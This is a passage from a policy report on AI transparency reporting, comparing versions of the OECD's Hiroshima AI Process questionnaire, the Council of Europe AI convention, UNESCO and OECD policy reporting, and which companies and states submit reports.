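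Having companies tick boxes on a list of good practices makes their reports easier to compare, but the list also shows them which answers a responsible company would give, so readers learn less about what a company would have thought of unprompted. A manager who has never arranged a formal root-cause analysis may remember a meeting after the last outage and tick that box. In the 1540 Committee's matrix, the UN's experts enter the codes after looking for a law to cite. Under the Hiroshima framework, the company ticks its own boxes, and readers can judge whether a tick is deserved only from the text beside it.

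The OECD also added questions about AI agents, which it defines as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. In question 14, an organisation states whether it develops or deploys such systems. If so, it ticks the controls it applies: limits on what the agent can do, human oversight or a way to interrupt it, monitoring, and logs of its actions. It can also tick "Not currently implemented", which is an unusually direct way for a company to admit a gap. Boxes elsewhere cover the risks of several agents interacting and whether users know when a system is acting on their behalf, for example by making a purchase.

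Some of the new material comes from outside the Code. Question 20 covers whether an organisation publishes statistics on how people use its AI, and the OECD traces it to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises. A footnote on risk thresholds refers to another set, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In 2024, six pilot participants had asked for a better match with other voluntary schemes, so that they could use one set of answers for several purposes. As a result, the questionnaire follows the Code less closely, and a company can now complete a Hiroshima report partly by describing how it keeps promises it made elsewhere.

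The framework helps small firms mainly by letting them tick boxes instead of writing long answers. A start-up that builds on a larger company's model can also tick a box in the cybersecurity questions to show that it has delegated its cybersecurity responsibilities by contract. Organisations can save an unfinished report and return to it later, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, whereas reports in the 2024 pilot had to be completed in one session.

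It is less clear how much time the new form saves. In its instructions at the end of May 2026, the OECD estimated that the questionnaire takes three to four hours, depending on how easily an organisation can find the information and coordinate internally. But the instructions described only yes/no and open-ended questions, not multiple-choice lists, so the estimate may date from version 1.

### Which version 1 rules still apply

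On 18 June 2026, three weeks after the launch of version 2.0, the OECD was still posting the version 1 rules in nearly the same words. They included the attestation, yearly renewal, publication in full, the right to request non-public support, the limited check and all four grounds for delisting. The heading still called version 2.0 a pilot, so the OECD may not have revised the text yet. Unless the OECD has since replaced them, these rules remain in force, but some fit the new form poorly.

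Under the posted rules, organisations "must answer all questions". But the OECD now recommends only 22 of the 31 questions to deployers, and it offers "Not applicable" as an answer to many. It also explicitly lets organisations leave irrelevant stages blank in the question on an AI system's life cycle. A complete report can therefore contain much less information than it could in 2025. A reader needs to check how often a company chose "Not applicable" and whether that was plausible.

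The wording on renewal is also inconsistent. The rules require a new report every year, but the OECD's launch announcement (2026) said that organisations "are invited to update their reports annually". The softer wording dates back to at least February 2025, when Inside Global Tech described organisations as "invited" to update annually. The OECD seems to use it when recruiting. Under the rules, letting a report lapse gives the OECD grounds to delist a company, whereas the softer wording makes updating optional.

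The Word version of the questionnaire no longer includes the attestation, a box that companies ticked to confirm that their reports were accurate. The attestation may well remain in the online form, which organisations must use to submit their answers. If it does not, companies would still be subject to the posted rule, but it would be harder to hold an individual signatory to the claim that a report is accurate.

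### Incident management in the two versions

The Code refers to incidents under both Action 2 and Action 4, and the OECD asks about them in several places in each version. The table compares the main questions.

| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from incident reports | Yes or no (1d) | A tick box (2), plus a description of how reports lead to new risk assessments and corrective action (2.B) |
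| Reports from outsiders | Open question, combined with one on outside expertise (1f) | Whether the organisation receives reports, shares them, or both (3), and which of 12 named groups have access, always or ad hoc (3.A) |
| Response to incidents | Open question (2h) | Four tick boxes, one of them "Other" (13) |
| Internal records | Whether the organisation documents its response and, "if so, how" (4d) | Yes, no or not applicable (23), plus a description of how it keeps and uses the records (23.A) |
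| Sharing with the public | A direct question (4f) | "Publicly" as one of four tick boxes (3.C), plus a description of what the organisation shares (3.D) |

Version 2.0 is clearly better at showing how companies learn from incidents. Companies now have to explain what happens after they receive a report, including one shared by another organisation, whereas in 2025 they could just answer "yes". The list of groups with access to the reporting channels is also more informative than an open text box, because it shows when a company gives access to its business customers but not to researchers.

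The OECD asks for less information about the response itself in version 2.0. It has replaced an open question on how an organisation addresses vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment with checkboxes for monitoring, root-cause analysis, and emergency controls over AI agents. The new question is not marked as required and has no mandatory text. Some of the same information may appear in the answers on corrective action and record keeping, but a reader could have expected more detail in a version 1 report about what a company does in the first hours of an emergency.

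The record-keeping question has hardly changed. In both versions, the OECD asks whether organisations document the steps they take "to address reported incidents" and keep those records internally. In the new version, it also invites companies to describe when an incident must be reported to senior leaders or outsiders, but this is optional. That information would be among the most useful in a company's report because it shows how serious an incident must be before others learn of it.

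The OECD does not ask organisations in either version of the questionnaire how many incidents they had, or to describe any of them. It also does not define "incident", although nine pilot participants wanted it to explain ambiguous terms. Two companies could give identical answers about their logs and procedures even if one had few incidents that year and the other had disastrous ones.

### Whether a company can avoid naming its risks

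In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which AI risks the companies acknowledge. They credit version 2.0 of the framework with several improvements, but argue that a company could still file a report "without naming any of the AI risks it faces or how it mitigates them".

A model developer could answer parts of the OECD's questionnaire truthfully while revealing very little. Question 1 is about how the developer defines or classifies risks, and it could tick the box for an internal taxonomy, which it does not have to reproduce. The OECD then asks for the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", but organisations without formal thresholds may describe their decision-making instead. Such a developer could write that a committee of executives considers severe risks case by case. The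 OECD adds that organisations "may also" give examples of situations in which their models could pose an intolerable risk, so the developer could leave these out.

In response to question 7.A, on its whole approach to risk management, the company writes that it reviews its practices every quarter and escalates serious concerns to the same committee. It has answered the main questions on risk without mentioning weapons, cyberattacks or models that copy themselves, all of which the G7 listed in the Code. OECD staff would have no reason to return the report, because every required field is filled in.

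The company would find other subjects harder to avoid. The OECD requires it to describe the measures it uses to ensure data quality and fairness (7.B) and its main privacy measures (10.A), and to indicate which safeguards it uses to reduce the risk of outputs that infringe copyright (9.B). Each question ties a mitigation to a particular kind of harm, so Saeri and colleagues go too far if they mean that a company could complete the form without revealing how it mitigates any risk at all.

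When a company describes its privacy measures, it is responding to a risk that the OECD named in the question, and it does not have to state whether its own systems endanger anyone's privacy. The OECD also offers examples and optional prompts about weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models, but it never requires a company to take a position on these risks.

The 2024 pilot came closer to requiring one. Its first question was how an organisation identifies "the risks referenced in Action 1", and the G7's full list appeared directly above it. A company could still have answered in general terms, but readers would have noticed which risks it skipped. Version 1 omitted both the list and the reference to it, probably as part of the effort to shorten the form.

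Companies seem to be selective when they choose their own topics. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, Saeri and colleagues found that 85 percent publicly acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The documents they reviewed included any Hiroshima reports they found. The sample had at most 15 of these developers and excluded companies without a stock market listing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also left out documents about individual models, such as system cards, where a developer would be most likely to discuss dangerous capabilities. Readers who follow a company's links to its system cards may therefore find information that its Hiroshima report omits.

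Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to require organisations to link risks to mitigations, which is currently missing. They cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which requires an organisation to list every control in a set catalogue and justify in writing why it included or excluded each one. The OECD could similarly give each of the G7's seven groups of risk its own row in a table, where the organisation would state whether it considers itself exposed and what it does about the risk. The questionnaire already has tables like this for stakeholders and for the stages of an AI system's life. If a developer wrote "not applicable" beside biological weapons, outside experts could then dispute that claim.

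## How states report on their AI policies

Governments describe their AI policies chiefly to the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD, rather than to the 1540 Committee, which asks about weapons but not about AI. The three bodies' texts on AI deal mostly with human rights, ethics and general policy. The Council of Europe has the strongest reporting rule of the three but has not yet received any reports.

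### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024 it opened a treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a party and "periodically thereafter", with no fixed interval (Council of Europe, 2024). The Conference is made up of the parties' own representatives and also decides the format of the reports.

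The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU did so on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. Fifteen signatories are member states, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

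The EU's two-year reporting period has not started either, because under treaty law a signatory cannot become a party until the treaty is in force. If four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified on 15 November 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 March 2027 and the first reports would be due by 1 March 2029. The Conference has twelve months from entry into force to agree on its rules of procedure, which it needs before it can settle the reporting format, so governments might have no template until 2028.

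Signatories could supply information before they ratify the convention. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) strongly encourages the parties to invite these signatories to share what they are doing about AI risks. The United States, Japan and Canada have all signed and could be invited, but they would be free to decline.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, cites Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, to explain the delay. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law": it has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it serves mainly as a signal because its institutions have not started work. A government improves its reputation by signing, while ratification may require a vote in parliament and new domestic rules. Signatories must already avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose,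 but they can take credit for supporting the convention for years before they have to report on their own conduct.

Some important countries, such as China, may never report, because only Council of Europe members, the EU and eleven other states that joined the negotiations can sign the convention. Once it enters into force, the Council of Europe could invite China to join, but only if every party agreed. The EU would presumably send one report for all its member states, since none of them has signed in its own name.

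### What a party would have to report

A party must report on how it applies the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them, and on how it addresses risks from other private actors. For these other actors, which include most AI developers, each party can choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, as has the EU, which will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen to take other measures. These public declarations are the closest thing to self-reports that the convention has produced, though they describe intentions.

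The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures for dealing with private actors. A government could therefore truthfully report that it relies on promises from industry, such as those made under the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. To judge whether those promises meant much, a reader would have to consult the companies' own reports.

Article 16 comes closest to addressing dangerous AI capabilities. It requires each party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks of AI systems, including, where appropriate, tests before first use. A party must also assess whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. But the article ties these risks to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", and the convention does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

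A government could still argue that an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life, and describe its safeguards under Article 16. Another government with the same safeguards might read Article 16 as a rule about biased welfare algorithms and leave them out. Unless the Conference adds a specific question to the template, readers will not be able to tell whether a government that reports no safeguards has none or just left them out.

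The exclusions in Article 3 could remove much of the most relevant information:

- **National security.** Parties do not have to apply the convention to AI activities that protect their national security interests. A commercial chatbot stays in scope even if it also has military uses, but a government could withhold its security agency's tests of whether that chatbot helps with weapons.
- **National defence.** The convention does not cover defence at all, so a party has no duty to report on military AI.
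- **Research and development.** Systems "not yet made available for use" fall outside the convention unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a model, its design and development should in principle comply too. The exclusion therefore matters most for models that a developer never releases, perhaps because they are too dangerous.

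Article 25 partly makes up for the research exclusion. It requires parties to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research. A government that learned of an alarming laboratory result could use this provision to warn the others before its next report, but the words "as appropriate" give it considerable discretion not to.

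### Who would read the reports

The Conference of the Parties is supposed to help the parties apply the convention and to identify problems. It can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text, and it can hold public hearings. As Portfolio points out, it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The parties did not commit to an independent expert committee that would review each report and question the government, as the UN's human rights committees do, though the Conference may propose ways to bring in outside expertise. It has no fixed schedule of meetings, so a report could go unread for some time.

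The convention also does not specify whether the reports will be public. The Conference could settle this in its rules of procedure. If it kept the reports confidential, journalists and researchers could not compare a government's report with what they know about its conduct.

Each party must also have its own independent oversight bodies, with enough powers, expertise and resources to check compliance at home. These bodies may be more useful than the Conference, because they can find out about a hospital's or police force's AI system without relying on a national report. However, the explanatory report allows a party to place this function inside a government body, so their independence may vary.

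### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, reaches far more countries. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. States apply it voluntarily, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021). But member states "need to report back" on how they have implemented such a text, according to a brochure from Unesco.nl, a Dutch UNESCO site. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, used softer wording in a statement reproduced in Beijing Normal University's *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, saying that UNESCO would "ask them to report regularly on their progress and practices".

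UNESCO's approach is nearly the reverse of Resolution 1540's, because it expects states to report on advice they are free to ignore. At worst, a candid report could show that a government had not followed the advice it voted for in 2021.

Governments have reasons not to be fully candid in their reports. The Recommendation opposes the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet Global Issues notes that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI to watch minorities and dissidents. UNESCO officials acknowledged "difficult conversations" before the adoption but named no country. A government that runs such a system is unlikely to describe it in a report on its ethical progress, and UNESCO cannot send inspectors to look for it.

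The UNESCO text has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation and sets out 11 policy areas, including data, gender, the environment, education, labour and health. None is devoted to weapons or other catastrophic risks. A government could raise these risks under a broader heading such as governance, but a report that covered every area might well omit them.

UNESCO's secretariat normally condenses the answers it receives on a recommendation into a summary for the organisation's governing bodies, and member states then discuss it. The summary can show general trends, for instance that many countries now have an AI strategy, but it is a poor way to check whether one country's report is accurate.

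### Why a Readiness Assessment is not a report

UNESCO also helps governments assess how prepared they are for AI, using its Readiness Assessment Methodology. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) presents this as one of its tools for implementing the Recommendation. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO has worked on baseline diagnostics and draft action plans with nearly 60 countries, most of them in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. The figure doesn't show how many states have sent periodic reports, because a country can do an assessment without reporting and vice versa.

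Governments write their own periodic reports, but outsiders do at least part of the work on an assessment, as they do on the 1540 matrix. For example, xs.uz's *Uzbekistan's AI implementation and development strategy reviewed* describes how international and national experts studied Uzbekistan and a UNESCO expert then presented their conclusions at the organisation's General Conference in Samarkand.

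The government still strongly influences the result, because it has to cooperate, its own country's experts take part, and it expects help with an action plan. The Uzbek account emphasises the country's "systematic reforms", as one would expect from a presentation at a conference the country hosted. An assessment may still uncover a missing law or a shortage of trained staff that officials had overlooked. But it serves as a baseline for a country starting to adopt AI, and most countries in the programme are not ones where companies build the most capable models.

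### The OECD's database and index

The OECD's Council adopted the OECD AI Principles as a Recommendation to governments on 22 May 2019. The OECD collects information on national AI policies in a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points can add entries, and OECD analysts can update them.

For example, the OECD's entry *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a short summary of the UNESCO Recommendation. A national contact point added it on 11 May 2026, and an OECD analyst updated it on 17 May. The entry does not show what the analyst changed or whether anyone checked the summary against the original.

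Readers can filter the database to find out which policies exist, then look up the law or strategy itself. However, as with the 1540 matrix, an entry does not show whether anyone enforces the law, and a missing entry is only weak evidence that no policy exists.

The OECD.AI Index adds scores for countries. Readers can compare two governments' scores more easily than two lists of policies, but an index's designers have to decide in advance what to count and how much weight to give it. If an index gives credit for having an AI strategy, a government can raise its score by publishing one, even if the strategy changes nothing. A single total can also hide a serious weakness. A country with good data, skills and research funding could score well overall despite having no rules on AI that helps people make weapons, unless the index had a separate indicator for such rules and gave it enough weight.

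### Looking for rules on dangerous capabilities

The table compares the channels on the points that matter most to someone looking for information about catastrophic risks.

| Channel | Who writes | Catastrophic risks | Publication | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe report | The party | No explicit mention in the convention; template not yet set | Not settled | Conference of the Parties, once it exists |
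| UNESCO periodic report | The government | No policy area devoted to them | Normally a summary | Member states, on the basis of the summary |
| UNESCO Readiness Assessment | International and national experts | Concerned with readiness to adopt AI | UNESCO presented Uzbekistan's main findings publicly | The experts make their own assessment |
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | National contact points and OECD analysts | Only if someone adds a relevant policy | Yes | Analysts update entries |

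If a government required developers to test before release whether their most capable models could help with biological weapons, an official might have to explain that rule three times, in three formats. The government's contact point could add the rule to the OECD's public database. The government might also mention it to UNESCO under governance, though the summary could omit it. If the government had joined the Council of Europe convention and the convention were in force, it could also describe the rule under Article 16.

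A reader could learn from any of these accounts that the rule exists and perhaps which ministry is responsible for it. To judge whether the rule works, the reader would need to know which models the developers tested, what the tests found, and whether the government ever stopped a release. A government could volunteer those facts, but none of the three bodies clearly requires it to, and much of the information would probably be secret for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality.

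A government without such a rule might submit much the same reports. It could accurately describe its AI strategy, data protection law and ethics council without mentioning biological weapons.

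## Submission rates: who reports, who is missing and who reports again

A submission rate is the share of those asked or expected to report who did so in a given period. The Council of Europe has no rate yet because no report is due. The rate for Resolution 1540 is simple to calculate because the Security Council called on all states to report, and the UN has 193 members. Neither the G7 nor the OECD has listed the organisations it expects to report under the Hiroshima framework, so the company rate for 2026 ranges from about a third to about two-thirds, depending on which companies one counts.

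### States: nearly all have reported once

About half of the UN's members had reported by early 2005, a few months after the October 2004 deadline. The share has risen since, but more and more slowly.

| Date | States with a first report | UN members | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 124 | 191 | 65% |
| End of 2015 | 176 | 193 | 91% |
| 2016 | 177 | 193 | 92% |
| 2019 (Security Council meeting S/PV.8487) | 182 | 193 | 94% |
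| 1 January 2023 | 185 | 193 | 96% |

The Committee received 52 first reports in the ten years after 2005, but only nine in the seven years after that. Eight states had still not submitted one at the start of 2023.

These figures count each state once, however long ago it reported. A government that sent three pages in 2004 and never reported again counts as much as the United Kingdom, which has sent four reports. Even the latest of those four, from 2013, was seven years old when the Committee approved the UK's matrix in December 2020.

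It is much harder to say how many states have updated their reports. By mid-December 2005, 42 governments had sent an update, which was 34 percent of those that had reported and a reasonable start. The Security Council set a deadline for the first report but no interval for later ones, so an update is never overdue and there is no obvious denominator for a later rate. The UN's running total of first reports does not show how many governments have updated since 2005, or how old their latest reports typically are.

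A rate of 96 percent therefore means that nearly every government has described its controls at least once since 2004, but those descriptions may be out of date.

### Companies: from 19 reports to 35

The Hiroshima numbers are much smaller. The OECD announced the first 19 reports in spring 2025, in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. A twentieth, from the outsourcing company TELUS Digital, followed in May. The OECD's first analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered 20 organisations. Four more reports arrived in October and November, and Infosys, an Indian IT company, brought the year's total to 25 on 29 December.

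All 13 companies that had pledged to take part when the framework opened (OECD, 2025) submitted reports that year. Amazon was the last, with a report dated 31 October 2025, more than six months after the first deadline.

The OECD received 31 reports between June and September 2026 and published them all on 2 October. Four more appeared in November, according to the OECD's public list as of 30 November. That makes 35 reports in 2026 and 44 different organisations over the two years.

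The OECD's deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, said at the launch of version 2.0 that 25 companies had reported in the first year. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, an article in a French business magazine, called this a modest result for an initiative backed by the main G7 economies. One of the 25 was a school rather than a company, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

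### Who the reporters are

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest description of the first round in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. They counted 24 reporters, before Infosys joined. Japan supplied nine of them and the United States seven. Canada and Germany had two apiece, while Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea had a single reporter each.

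Eighteen of the 24 organisations were large enterprises with at least 250 employees. Three were medium-sized, with 50 to 249, and three were micro enterprises with fewer than ten. No organisation with 10 to 49 employees reported. The group included developers of foundation models (large general models that others build products on), cloud providers, telecommunications operators and consultancies.

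Nine of the 31 reports published in the second round, in October 2026, came from France, which had no reporters in 2025. Japan had seven, the United States six and Canada four, while Germany, India, Luxembourg, Romania and South Korea had one each.

Recruitment is the most likely reason for the French surge. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris at an event organised by a French-hosted business group. Japan, which started the Hiroshima process, had supplied the most reporters the year before. The HAIP Partners Community is a group of 27 companies and international organisations that help governments promote the process, and Bogen and colleagues found that most of the AI developers and deployers in it had reported. But a presidency does not guarantee reports. Italy held it in 2024, while the OECD was designing the framework, yet no Italian organisation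 has reported in either year, and neither has any British organisation.

Many of the newcomers, such as the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi, mainly use AI or build products on it. The most prominent exception is Cohere, a Canadian company that develops its own large models. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, so most have something to report about newer kinds of system. But the rise from 25 reports to 31 does not mean that the framework covers more of the companies that build the most capable models.

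### One set of reports, several rates

The table gives the company rate for five groups that someone could reasonably expect to report.

| Group | Size | Reported | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that pledged by February 2025 | 13 | 13 in 2025 | 100% |
| Organisations named as pledging in May 2026 | 55 | 20 by 30 November 2026 | 36% |
| Organisations that reported in 2025 | 25 | 16 in 2026 | 64% |
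| Task force that helped design the framework | 17 | 8 in 2025 and 8 in 2026 | 47% in both years |
| Eight leading developers | 8 | 5 in 2025, 4 in 2026 | 63%, then 50% |

The OECD's 2026 list includes an unnamed American entry that is very probably Google's. The 2025 list also has one, and comparing that list with the table of reporters by Bogen and colleagues shows that the entry is Google's. The table here therefore counts the 2026 entry as Google's too.

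In May 2026 the OECD named 55 organisations that had promised to complete the new questionnaire. A blank cell in the list, between Fujitsu and H Company, probably belongs to Google. If so, 21 of 56 organisations (38 percent) had reported by the end of November. Those still missing included Amazon, Mistral AI, Capgemini and Zalando. They may still keep their promise, since the OECD accepts reports at any time. It had encouraged organisations to file by 1 September to be included in its next analysis, then extended that date to 15 January 2027.

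A pledge is a poor predictor of who reports. Ten named organisations in the October batch were not on the pledge list, including Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi. The perfect submission record of 2025 may be partly due to the small number of companies involved, most of them large and already closely associated with the process.

**The task force.** Seventeen organisations helped to develop the reporting framework, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Bogen and colleagues observed that fewer than half of them reported in the first round. That was still true in the second, when OpenText reported for the first time and Amazon, whose cloud division sat on the task force, did not report again. (Both figures count Google's report for Google DeepMind as well, because the OECD lists the two separately.)

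Eight members have never reported: Databricks, iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Mistral AI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the non-profit SaferAI. The last three are not obvious candidates for a report on commercial AI development. Without them, and counting Google and DeepMind as one company, 8 of the remaining 13 members (62 percent) have reported at least once. This figure is fairer than 47 percent, but five companies with inside knowledge of the questionnaire have still not filled it in.

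### The leading developers

Any list of leading developers is a matter of judgement. The eight here are large or well-known companies in eligible countries that develop their own general-purpose models.

| Developer | On the task force | Report in 2025 | Pledge in May 2026 | Report in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Probably | Very probably |
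| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes, in October | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No | No |

No Chinese laboratory appears in the OECD's list in either year. Adding DeepSeek and Alibaba to the group would lower the 2026 rate from 50 to 40 percent. The lack of Chinese reports is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how the world's most capable AI systems are managed, and more reports from French software firms do not close it.

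### Who reported again, and when

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 reported again in 2026. They were Google and the three other developers shown in the table, along with Data Privacy and AI, Fayston, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Salesforce and TELUS.

Only Hitachi and Infosys renewed within 12 months, as the OECD's rules require. Both had filed in late 2025, so even a report in September 2026 met the deadline. The first reports from the other 14 had appeared between February and April 2025, and the OECD received none of the new batch before June 2026. If only renewals within 12 months are counted, the renewal rate was 8 percent rather than 64.

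The OECD bears much of the responsibility for this. In March 2026, shortly before most renewals fell due, it posted a notice on its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* page that a streamlined version would be available soon. Version 2.0 opened on 28 May. Companies that renewed on time would have had to complete a questionnaire that was about to be replaced, so it was sensible to wait. The next round will be a better test, provided the OECD does not change the form again.

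Nine organisations had not renewed by 30 November 2026: ABEJA, AI21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, a small American research and education service. More than a year had passed since the publication of each one's last report, though ABEJA was only 12 days past the one-year mark. Five (ABEJA, Amazon, KYP.ai, Preferred Networks and SoftBank) had pledged in May to use the new form. Some of the nine may have submitted reports that the OECD has yet to publish, since it released the previous 31 all at once.

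### Organisations that cannot report

A laboratory based in China would fail the OECD's eligibility check even if it wanted to report, because China meets none of the conditions on where an organisation must be based. The absence of Chinese laboratories is therefore not evidence that they refused.

The same rule also excludes organisations from some countries that support the framework. The HAIP Friends Group, whose members endorse the Hiroshima process, includes 57 countries and one region. Bogen and colleagues identify 13 member countries whose organisations cannot take part: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. They add that Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may qualify through the EU, and that Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD.

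Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the framework to every Friends Group country. This would be an easy improvement. It makes little sense to ask the Emirati government to promote a questionnaire that Emirati developers are not allowed to fill in. But China would still be excluded unless the OECD dropped or rewrote the jurisdiction test.

### Why eligible organisations stay away

Most research on the framework has involved organisations that took part. The OECD analysed submitted reports, and researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participants. Bogen and colleagues also sought out organisations that knew the framework but had not reported, as well as people who had barely heard of it. They received 110 survey responses and also conducted interviews. However, they combined the answers into general findings, so readers cannot match a reason to a particular company that did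 not report.

**Capacity.** Small firms may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete a report, according to Bogen and colleagues. Masaki gave the same reason for simplifying the form. No organisation with 10 to 49 employees reported in 2025, which fits this explanation. Renewals fit it less well, because 12 of the 18 large organisations in the Brookings table reported again, but so did two of the three micro enterprises. One of these, the Romanian firm MGOIT, had been the first organisation to report, eight days after the framework opened. The numbers are tiny, and small consultancies have a commercial reason to appear on an OECD web page beside Microsoft, but these renewals show that a very small organisation can report if it wants to. A lack of capacity also cannot explain why Amazon and Meta are missing.

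Some specialised firms told Bogen and colleagues that they saw the framework as a forum for developers of foundation models, which made it seem less relevant to them. TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections of its 2025 report "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. It did not report again, although its parent company did. Many new reporters mainly use AI, which suggests that the role-based questions in version 2.0 have had some success. A company that builds foundation models cannot justify not reporting by saying that the framework is irrelevant to it.

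About half of the survey respondents were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample probably leans toward people who already follow AI governance. Awareness among ordinary software companies must be lower. Low awareness may well be the main reason why most of the world's AI deployers have never filed a report, but it cannot explain why the five commercial task force members have not reported, since they helped to write the framework.

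**Unwillingness.** Bogen and colleagues point to a problem with incentives. A company with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell its report from a weaker competitor's, while a company with weak practices may not want a format that exposes the difference. They suggest that governments and large customers take reports into account when they award contracts or funding. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one of the study's contributors had moved to Amazon's cloud division by the time it appeared. This is a reason for some caution about its generally favourable view of the framework, though anyone can check its counts against the OECD's list.)

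Meta is the clearest test of these explanations. It has the money and staff to report, develops its own models and sat on the task force, so a lack of capacity, relevance or awareness does not explain its absence. By elimination, it either does not want to report or does not think reporting is worth the effort. The same is probably true of xAI, although it was not on the task force and may have given the framework less thought. Neither company appears to have explained its absence publicly, so this is an inference, and it does not show that either has something particular to hide. A company may also decline because it is tired of answering similar questions from several bodies.

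Mistral and Amazon are different, because both promised in May 2026 to report. Amazon has already done so once, after a long delay.

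## What company reports say and how far they can be compared

The companies that have filed Hiroshima reports describe broadly similar ways of managing risk. It is hard to tell which of them manages it best, because some answered the same questions for the whole company and others partly for particular models, and some wrote paragraphs where others wrote a line.

### Three studies of the first round

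Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 reports for the OECD in September 2025 and summarised them under the questionnaire's seven themes.

University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Most were Japanese companies, and four were American. The researchers then discussed their ideas with a wider group at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. *Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, their post on the OECD's blog, mainly covers why companies reported and which readers they had in mind.

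For their Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, ran a survey that received 110 responses, and interviewed designers of the framework, civil society representatives, and staff of major developers and deployers. Survey respondents were asked 8 to 20 questions, most of them open-ended, depending on how well they knew the framework and whether their organisation had reported. Researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation, so the survey is probably a better guide to what readers want from the reports than to what companies think of writing them.

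All three teams worked from what companies wrote or told them, and none set out to test whether it was true.

### What companies report doing

Developers of the most capable models use capability thresholds, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the September paper. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer adds safeguards. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) includes two. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards that it judges to "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases the model. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have such safeguards before it continues development.

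Many organisations also use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how people could misuse it or how it might fail. Some use AI tools to test other AI systems. An earlier OECD review of 19 reports, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that larger companies tend to concentrate on risks to society as a whole and smaller ones on risks in their own sector.

All 19 of those organisations reported several layers of safeguards, so that a later one can catch what an earlier one misses. OpenAI, for example, says it protects copyright by filtering known piracy sites out of its training data, removing duplicate passages that a model might memorise, training its models to refuse requests to recite protected works, and filtering their output. Other companies mention gradual releases, encryption and real-time monitoring.

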